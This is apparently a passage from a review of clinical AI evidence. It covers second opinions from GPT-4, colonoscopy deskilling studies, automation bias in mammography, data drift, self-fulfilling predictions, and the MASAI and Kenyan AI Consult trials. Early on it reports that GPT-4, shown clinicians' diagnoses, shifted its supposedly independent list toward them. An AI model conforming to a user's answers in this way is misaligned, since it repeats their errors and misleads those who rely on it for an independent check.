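As a safeguard, Xu, Hu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In their study, the order made no difference to final accuracy, but it changed the pattern of errors. When primary care doctors saw written explanations first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points.

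In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if an AI gives its opinion before or after the clinician does. The study involved 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with the clinician's and comment on disagreements. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first. The AI alone scored 87%. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but on final diagnoses and next steps clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first.

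The 75% and 82% come from the same clinicians, who answered each case and then revised their answers after seeing the AI's advice. Some of the gain may come from taking a second look at the case. Their scores on diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the AI apparently made their answers worse in about one case in twelve.

In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI gave a second opinion after the clinician, compared with 3% when the AI went first. GPT-4 had received the clinician's answers and apparently shifted its own towards them. A second opinion that copies the first repeats its errors, so it can correct fewer of them. Hospitals could avoid this by running the AI before it receives the clinician's view, then hiding the result until the clinician has answered.

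### Combining the trials

Meta-analysis can't yet show whether language models make clinicians more accurate. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten peer-reviewed studies comparing clinicians working with and without a model, but could combine only two or three for any one outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of adding a language model | 95% confidence interval |
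|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 2 | 1.59 times as high | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Diagnosis and management score | 2 | +4.88 points | +0.65 to +9.12 |
| Time per task | 3 | +0.4 minutes | −4.2 to +5.0 |

The interval for accuracy runs from a 92% fall to a 32-fold rise, which is too wide to show whether accuracy improves or worsens. The average gain of about five points in diagnosis and management scores is statistically significant, but it comes from two studies. The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, runs from 32 points worse to 41 points better, so a hospital can't assume that its own doctors would see the average gain.

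Models also improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26% to 36% of them had factual errors. Wang and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2025, before ALLIANCE and both trials with planted errors.

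## What happens to skills, safeguards and data after months of use

In most experiments on AI advice, each doctor uses the tool for an hour or two, but a hospital may use it for years. In that time, doctors can lose the habit of working without it, managers can remove checks that seem redundant, and patients and equipment will change. Any of these can make care worse even if the tool stays the same, and a trial of a few weeks would miss most of them.

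### Colonoscopy in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether experienced doctors who regularly use AI become worse at finding adenomas without it. At the end of 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. A trial at the centres switched the software on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it.

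They compared these colonoscopies with ones from the three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 at each centre after the launch, to allow time for doctors to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience.

| Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
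| Afterwards, AI off | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |
| Afterwards, all | 331 of 1,382 | 24.0% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

The last row matters most to a hospital because it covers the whole service. The service found adenomas in about 45 fewer patients per 1,000 than at the earlier baseline, a raw difference of 4.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 8.3). Even with the software on, the detection rate was three points lower than before it arrived, though after adjustment that difference could be due to chance. A manager who compared only AI days with non-AI days in the same months would conclude that the software raised detection by three points.

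The non-AI days may have been a poor concurrent control, because the same doctors treated both groups. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, said in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that earlier randomised trials might have the same flaw. In a meta-analysis of 44 trials, the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If using AI on other patients had lowered the control doctors' detection rate by six points, three-quarters of that eight-point gap would reflect their decline rather than a benefit of AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this idea is hard to support without checking whether the control doctors in each trial had used AI.

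### Whether AI caused the fall

The study was observational, and the centres also became busier over the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of similar length. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out.

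The patients also differed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas more than twice as often in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. But the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both age and sex, but they split age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and Zhou thinks differences between the groups probably remain.

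The results with AI on are a further reason for doubt. If the software adds about eight percentage points, as in the trials, detection on AI days should have risen well above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have begun to look less carefully whether the software was on or off, and the data fit both explanations.

The fall also varied widely between centres. At the centre with the highest starting rate, detection without AI dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%, and at another it dropped from 29.4% to 21.0%. At the other two, it fell by about one and four points. The two large falls may partly be a return to the average after an unusually good three months. Detection fell by only 2.9 points among the 14 male endoscopists, which was not significant, but by 15.1 points among the five women. Because so much of the result depends on a few people, a local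 cause is hard to rule out.

It is also unclear how much harm the missed adenomas would have done. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are small, but they show no sign that doctors were overlooking serious disease.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when the AI is off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation,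 and consider it unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong.

In their reply, the researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating, which seems right. It is a good reason to measure unassisted performance after adopting AI, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline.

### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial followed 13 endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

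| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

This is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes odds 24% lower than before. That would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. For the less experienced doctors, the first and last phases were about 17 months apart, so ordinary learning could have offset some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The count begins at 5 mm, so it would not show whether doctors had started to overlook only smaller polyps.

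Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after AI had gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that deskilling may be temporary. A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a hospital that had installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it for three years. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies in each kind of room, matched for patients' characteristics. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, while those who started below 25% did not change significantly.

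An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the study took place at a single hospital, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system on its research team. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, raises a different worry, that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. It points out that doctors found more adenomas of 6 mm and over, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the rooms without AI. Distraction could explain the difference in larger adenomas, but to explain the difference in cancers, doctors with AI would have to have overlooked more than half of the cancers they would otherwise have found. That is hard to believe, because these tumours are often large.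 A difference between the patients that the matching did not account for seems more likely.

The letter is right that the adenoma detection rate may be a poor measure once AI is in use. Before AI, a high rate was a sign of a careful doctor, but software can raise it by marking tiny adenomas without making the examination more thorough. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer. A hospital that tracks doctors' skills should therefore count larger and advanced adenomas separately.

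### Replacing a second reader

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Testing an AI tool alongside both readers cannot show what will happen when one of them leaves, though a few months of good results can make removing the second reader look like an obvious saving.

A second reader helps most when the two readers make different mistakes. If a tool replaces the second reader and the radiologist can see its marks, automation bias can lead the radiologist to repeat the tool's mistakes.

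An experiment published in *Radiology* in July 2026 measured how strong this effect can be. Ten readers judged 60 mammography cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the tool had failed to flag the cancer in 14 of the cases. For these cases, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, and they looked slightly less intently when using it. The researchers had chosen a set with a high proportion of AI errors, so such cases would be far less common in a screening service.

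Suppose each radiologist finds 80% of cancers, and a screening programme replaces the second radiologist with a tool that finds 90%. The table shows how many of every 1,000 cancers both would miss.

| Arrangement | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with independent errors | 40 |
| A radiologist and the tool read separately, and the clinic follows up whatever either finds | 20 |
| The radiologist sees the marks, and finds only 45% of the cancers the tool missed | 55 |
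| The same, and the radiologist also dismisses 3% of the tool's correct marks | 82 |

The second row shows the 20 missed cancers a manager might expect from multiplying the two miss rates (20% × 10%). In the last two rows, the radiologist's sensitivity on cancers the tool misses has fallen from 80% to 45%, about the same proportional drop as in the experiment. The radiologist therefore misses 55 of those 100 cancers, and also dismisses 3% of the 900 the tool marked, which adds 27. The total is 82 missed cancers, about double the original 40, even though the tool is more sensitive than the radiologist it replaced.

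The example overstates how well current care performs, because radiologists also tend to miss the same faint cancers. If the second radiologist finds only 60% of the cancers the first one missed, both miss 80 cancers, and the new arrangement performs about as well as the old one. A screening programme should count the cancers that only its second reader finds before it removes that reader. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the MASAI trial replaced standard double reading with AI-supported reading and found no loss of sensitivity.

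A programme can also keep the radiologist's errors more independent of the AI's by having the radiologist record a decision before the AI's marks appear. In an older study that tested AI as a separate reader, the AI found 246 of 269 cancers, about as many as standard double reading, according to AuntMinnie. Radiologists found the other 23, so their own reading was still useful. A human reader may also notice things the tool was not designed to detect, such as a sign of heart failure on an X-ray taken to check for pneumonia.

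### Changes in patients and equipment

A tool can also become less useful because its patients or data change, which researchers call drift. If a clinic starts to accept patients with milder symptoms, a smaller share of its patients will have the disease, so the tool's positive predictive value will fall. Milder disease is often harder to detect, so the tool's sensitivity may well fall too.

New equipment can cause a less visible problem. Suppose a tool's scores are normally distributed, with an average of 30 in healthy patients and 60 in sick ones, and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. If staff act on scores above 50, the tool flags 84% of sick patients and 2.3% of healthy ones. The hospital then buys a scanner that produces slightly different images, and every score drops by five points.

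| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 84% | 69% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The tool now misses almost twice as many sick patients. Staff would probably notice only fewer false alarms and see that as an improvement. The AUC would not reveal the problem either, because the tool still ranks the patients in the same order.

*Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes an absurd output, which a clinician can recognise at the bedside, from a gradual loss of accuracy, which shows up only across many patients, so someone has to look for it. The hospital can record every change to scanners, laboratory methods and record software, and plot the weekly share of patients above the threshold, for instance on a control chart. In the example, that share would fall abruptly in the week the new scanner arrived, long before anyone could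 confirm the missed diagnoses.

A jump in the alert rate may come from a fault in the tool or from something else, such as a bad flu season. To find out which, staff can compare scores from patients of similar age and severity on the old and new equipment.

### Predictions that change what happens

Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients as at high risk of death. In a silent trial, 40 of those 100 die, along with 18 of the other 900. The hospital then shows the flags to its doctors. The table gives two possible results.

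| What doctors do about a flag | Deaths among the 100 flagged | Deaths among the other 900 | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because they cannot see it | 40 | 18 | 40% | 69% |
| Treat the patient sooner | 20 | 18 | 20% | 53% |
| Withhold intensive care as futile | 70 | 18 | 70% | 80% |

In the second row, the tool has saved 20 lives but looks much less accurate, because patients it predicted would die are alive. In the third row, it has caused 30 deaths and looks more accurate than before. A hospital relying on a routine accuracy check would withdraw the helpful tool and keep the harmful one.

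van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, gave the third case its name. The danger is greatest where a prediction can lead doctors to give less treatment, as it might after a severe brain injury. If doctors stop treating everyone whom a model expects to die, no patient is left to prove it wrong.

Retraining can make matters worse. If a vendor updates the helpful tool with data from the second row, the new version will estimate such patients' risk of death at 20%, when the true risk without early treatment is 40%. It may stop flagging them, and doctors may stop treating them early. Training on the third row would produce a model that predicts almost no chance of survival for these patients, although 60 of every 100 survived when doctors treated them normally.

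Stable accuracy after launch can also be a bad sign. If staff act on alerts and their actions work, fewer of the flagged patients should come to harm, and the predicted risks should start to look too high. If predictions still match outcomes as well as they did in the silent trial, the tool has probably made little difference to patients.

A hospital can avoid this problem by judging the tool by how many patients die. If it hides the output for a random share of patients, it can still observe the first row and compare 58 deaths per 1,000 patients with either 38 or 88. It can also measure the tool's accuracy among patients whose doctors never saw the flag, and retrain the tool on those patients alone. But hiding a useful alert deprives some patients of its benefit, and once the alert has clearly reduced deaths, few doctors would agree to keep hiding it. The hospital then has to rely on comparisons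 with similar wards or hospitals that don't use the tool.

### Working without the tool

Every hospital needs a plan for the day the software fails, and the usual plan is to go back to working as before. But the old baseline describes staff who worked without AI every day. A few years later, some of them will be out of practice, others will have trained with the tool from the start, and the second reader may have gone. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," said Eric Poon, Duke Health's chief health information officer, whom Tanner (2026) quotes in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*

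Losing an old skill can be acceptable. In the same article, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at MetroHealth, recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology improved enough for surgeons to handle many of those complications without open surgery. The comparison works less well for detection, because a surgeon usually knows when an operation has gone wrong, but nobody in the room knows when the doctor and the software have both missed a polyp.

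*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regularly switching the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and auditing performance separately with and without it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy wants hospitals to monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*).

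The hospital should choose the AI-free sessions at random, as the Polish centres' trial did by switching the software on and off by date. If doctors choose, they will probably keep the AI on for difficult patients, which would make the comparison unfair. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a framework paper from September 2026, similarly notes that clinicians who get more help may simply have harder cases, and proposes periodic "AI-off anchors" on comparable cases. The hospital then compares the AI-free results with both its original baseline and current AI-assisted care. In Poland, only the comparison with the baseline showed a fall.

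Checking for lost skills in AI-free sessions takes time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, a clinic needs about 800 colonoscopies without AI in each period. If it does 5,000 colonoscopies a year and keeps one session in ten AI-free, collecting 800 without AI will take about 19 months. It would take far longer in breast screening, because cancers are rare. Test sessions on stored scans with known diagnoses are quicker and put no patient at a disadvantage, but readers who know they are taking a test may try harder.

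AI-free sessions probably make the fallback look better than it is, because staff know in advance that the tool will be off and the sessions give them practice. A real outage comes without warning and may also disable other systems.

Reading speed without the tool needs testing too. Suppose a tool that drafts reports cuts the average reading time from ten minutes to eight, and the hospital uses the time saved to take on more scans, until its one radiologist is again busy 80% of the time, reading six scans an hour. If the tool fails and each scan takes ten minutes again, six scans fill the hour and leave no time to clear a backlog. If the radiologist is out of practice and needs 11 minutes, a department that works around the clock falls behind by about 13 scans a day. It would need extra readers on call to keep up during an outage, even if every report were as accurate as before.

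## Randomised trials of the whole workflow

A hospital can study a tool's accuracy, the queues it creates and its effect on clinicians' judgment separately, but all three affect patients together. A randomised trial compares the whole AI-assisted workflow with current care over the same months. Random assignment should spread sicker patients, better doctors and bad flu seasons about evenly between the groups, but only if the trial randomises enough units, whether patients, doctors or clinics.

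### What to randomise

| Researchers randomise | How habits or work can cross between groups | Other drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The same clinicians treat both groups | Staff have to switch between two ways of working |
| Clinicians | Colleagues talk and share patients | Needs more patients |
| Days or sessions | The same staff work on both, and unfinished work carries over | Weekdays differ |
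| Care teams or clinics | Only through staff who move | Needs many more patients, and a few clinics may differ by chance |
| Order of rollout | Only through staff who move | Other changes over time can look like the tool's effect |

Randomising patients gives the most units, so the groups are usually very similar. The difficulty is contamination, in which clinicians carry habits from one group to the other. A doctor who learns from a tool to check kidney function before prescribing will probably do so for control patients too. Suppose a tool lowers a complication rate from 10% to 8%, but control patients get half the benefit because their doctors have learned from it. The trial then measures a gain of one percentage point instead of two, and needs about four times as many patients to detect it.

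Contamination can also make a tool look better than it is if using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy centres.

Randomising clinicians keeps each of them in one group. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

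design effect = 1 + (patients per cluster − 1) × intracluster correlation

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics, so each clinician's patients formed a cluster. The intracluster correlation is 0 if outcomes within a cluster are no more alike than outcomes in different clusters, and 1 if they are identical. The researchers expected about 90 patients per clinician and planned for a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. Randomising the clinics instead, with about 580 patients each and the same correlation, would have raised the design effect to 4.3. The trial's 9,347 patients would then have provided as much information as about 2,200 independent patients, compared with about 6,200 under the design they used.

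Randomising larger units makes sense when staff work closely together. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, describe a US trial that randomised 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to work with or without AI readings of heart tracings. Teams with the readings diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients, and the other teams in 1.6%. Most differences between teams should even out across 120 of them, whereas a single unusually good hospital could decide the result of a trial with only four.

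Randomising days is cheap, but it works best when staff finish each patient's care on the same day. In LungIMPACT, X-rays from days with and without prioritisation could wait on the same reading list. Alternating whole weeks would leave fewer patients near a changeover.

Randomising the order of rollout suits a hospital group that plans to install a tool everywhere but can't do it all at once. Every site starts without the tool and begins using it on a randomly chosen date, as in the trials of stroke software and septic shock alerts. More of the patients treated with the tool come from later months, when care may have improved for other reasons, so the analysis has to compare sites with and without the tool in the same month.

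### Why the control group must get real current care

A perfectly randomised trial can still mislead a hospital if its control group gets worse care than the hospital now provides. ALLIANCE showed how much this can matter, because its control doctors gained as much accuracy from ordinary search tools as the other doctors did from AI.

Current care in breast screening varies by country, and European programmes normally use two readers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A Swedish trial that compared AI with a single radiologist would therefore have overstated the AI's benefit over current care by about that much.

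*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews three prospective studies with different comparisons. MASAI compared AI-supported reading with double reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and the detection rate was 1.04 times that of double reading (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI-STREAM took place in South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Its detection rate was 5.70 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without. The review calculates a combined detection ratio of 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55) but advises against using it, because the studies made different comparisons. A hospital learns more from the study whose control group most resembles its own service.

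### MASAI

The MASAI researchers randomised 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. The imaging system assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram, so neither she nor the radiographer knew which group she was in.

In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to read the images before switching on the software's marks, which were available for scores of 8 and above. They were also told to recall women whose mammograms scored in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in the region.

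The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read. This spread their skills across the groups, but using AI could also have changed how they read without it. If it had gradually made them worse, detection in the control group should have fallen. Radiologists found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 40,000 control women and 4.6 per 1,000 among the last 13,000, calculated by subtracting the earlier results from the final totals. The difference is only about six cancers, which could easily be chance.

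The software failed to process 342 women's mammograms, so radiologists read those in the usual way. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group, which is the right choice for testing a workflow because the software would also fail on some mammograms in a screening service.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026).

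| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of that interval was below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20 that the researchers had set, so the AI-supported workflow was non-inferior. The researchers were prepared to accept an increase of up to 20%, or about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, in return for less reading work.

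An interim safety check after 80,000 women had a much looser limit. Lång and colleagues required only that radiologists in the AI group find more than three cancers per 1,000 women. Current care found 5.1 per 1,000, so detection could have fallen by two-fifths without breaching the limit. The detection rate with AI was 6.1 per 1,000.

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The researchers counted readings, not minutes, so the time saved could be less than 44% if a radiologist takes longer over each reading when there are AI marks to check and no second reader.

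### Why "12% fewer interval cancers" says too much

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) described "significant decreases". The 12% difference was 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women. If the two workflows were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time.

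The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, that is between 70 fewer and 28 more. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not establish a decrease. The trial also met its margin only narrowly, since by the usual formula for the confidence interval, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have put the upper limit for the ratio of the two rates at 1.21, just outside the margin.

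The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (*P* = 0.031), but the researchers calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. Every extra cancer found at screening therefore raises the figure, even one that would never have caused symptoms.

Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, so the AI group had 65 more cancers in total (420 against 355). Randomisation should have given the groups similar numbers of women with cancer, so unless chance played a large part, most of the extra tumours would otherwise have gone undetected during follow-up. If both groups had had 355 cancers in total, with 82 in the AI group still appearing between screenings, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 76.9%, and the gain would have been less than half of that reported.

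### What MASAI leaves open

Radiologists in the AI group found more invasive cancers (270 against 217) and more early, in situ cancers (68 against 45). Finding a tumour early can save a woman's life if the tumour would later have become dangerous, but if it would never have harmed her, she has been overdiagnosed and has treatment she did not need.

Hernström and colleagues think most of the additional cancers matter clinically. About half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade, and the lowest grade did not increase. The additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, also describes the benefit as real. The absence of extra low-grade in situ disease is good evidence for that view. The small size of the invasive cancers is weaker evidence, because both early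 detection and overdiagnosis would produce more small tumours.

Later screening rounds could help settle this. If AI brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group next time. But many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI, so women from the control group may soon have AI-supported screening too, which would make the groups harder to compare.

It is also uncertain how well the results apply elsewhere. All the mammograms were read at one centre, mostly by experienced radiologists, and the trial used one make of mammography machine and one version of the software. Sweden screens most women every 18 to 24 months, and a longer gap would give missed cancers more time to grow. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes that the gains depend on the tool and on how a programme uses it. Ignacio Miranda Gómez,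 a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), says the trial has not evaluated long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

Even so, for a European programme with two readers per mammogram, MASAI is much better evidence than an accuracy study, because it compared a complete workflow with the care women were already getting and counted the cancers each workflow missed.

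### AI Consult in Kenya

The AI Consult trial took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. The version of AI Consult in the trial used OpenAI's GPT-4o and showed a red alert for critical problems.

Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Control officers used the same electronic records and their normal sources of information. They worked in a network that already had regular audits and peer review, which may have left less room for improvement than at other clinics.

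Randomising officers reduced contamination but did not eliminate it. Officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases. The researchers excluded 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups. A configuration error also briefly gave some control officers access to the tool, which affected 45 consultations.

A panel of family doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 consultations. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with fever, or in how often they started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

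The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for slightly more patients with the tool (102 of 4,693, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

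An invented example shows how adjustment can reverse the direction.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 26 of 2,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 3,000 (2.3%) | 66 of 3,000 (2.2%) |

The failure rate is about a quarter lower with the tool at each clinic but slightly higher overall, because more of the tool group went to the clinic whose patients were sicker. The Kenyan groups were also unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. Adjustment is therefore reasonable, but "23% fewer failures" is the wrong description of the result. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

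The tool did not appear to cause harm. The panel rated about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert outputs as safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. There were 14 hospitalisations or deaths in the AI group and 17 in the control group, far too few to rule out a rare danger. Officers followed the red-alert advice fully in only 19.5% of the sampled consultations and partly in another 57.3%, which may have limited the tool's effect.

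### Why the next trial might need 139,000 patients

Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial that could detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was a lot to expect from a tool that gives advice. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂, the number of patients in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The table applies this formula to the Kenyan figures, before any allowance for clustering or for patients who drop out.

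| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, halved | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4,600 |
| Treatment failure, 23% lower | 2.0% | 1.54% | 26,000 |
| Hospitalisation or death, 23% lower | 0.37% | 0.28% | 143,000 |

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, which is close to the figure in the last row. The paper gives a figure of more than 100,000 for rare events such as hospitalisation and death. A trial that kept treatment failure as its outcome would need about 39,000 people with the planned design effect of 1.5.

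Researchers often avoid such large trials by choosing a process measure, such as whether the doctor chose the right treatment. Almost every patient contributes information, so a few thousand patients may be enough. But the value of a process measure depends on how closely it is linked to patients' health. Treatment time is a reasonable outcome in stroke, where delay causes disability, but reporting time was a poor guide to diagnosis in LungIMPACT. A higher rating for a clinical note is a weak measure unless better notes lead to different treatment.

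Measures of efficiency have similar limits. In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OrthoPilot, a language-model system for orthopaedic care, in an eight-month randomised deployment with 8,240 inpatients in Shanghai. Cases per bed rose by 9.7%. That is valuable if patients recover as well as before, but the figure would also rise if doctors sent people home too early, so a hospital would also want to see readmissions and complications.

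A trial can also enrol patients who are more likely to have a bad outcome. Before allowing for clustering, detecting a 23% reduction in treatment failures would take about 4,800 patients if 10% of patients had them, compared with 26,000 if 2% did. The result would apply mainly to high-risk patients, but they also have the most to gain.

### Fifty-four trials

Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of AI in health care, which did not include MASAI or the AI Consult trial. They classified 40 (74.1%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. Their table of studies lists 39 as positive and five as mixed, but this hardly changes the overall result.

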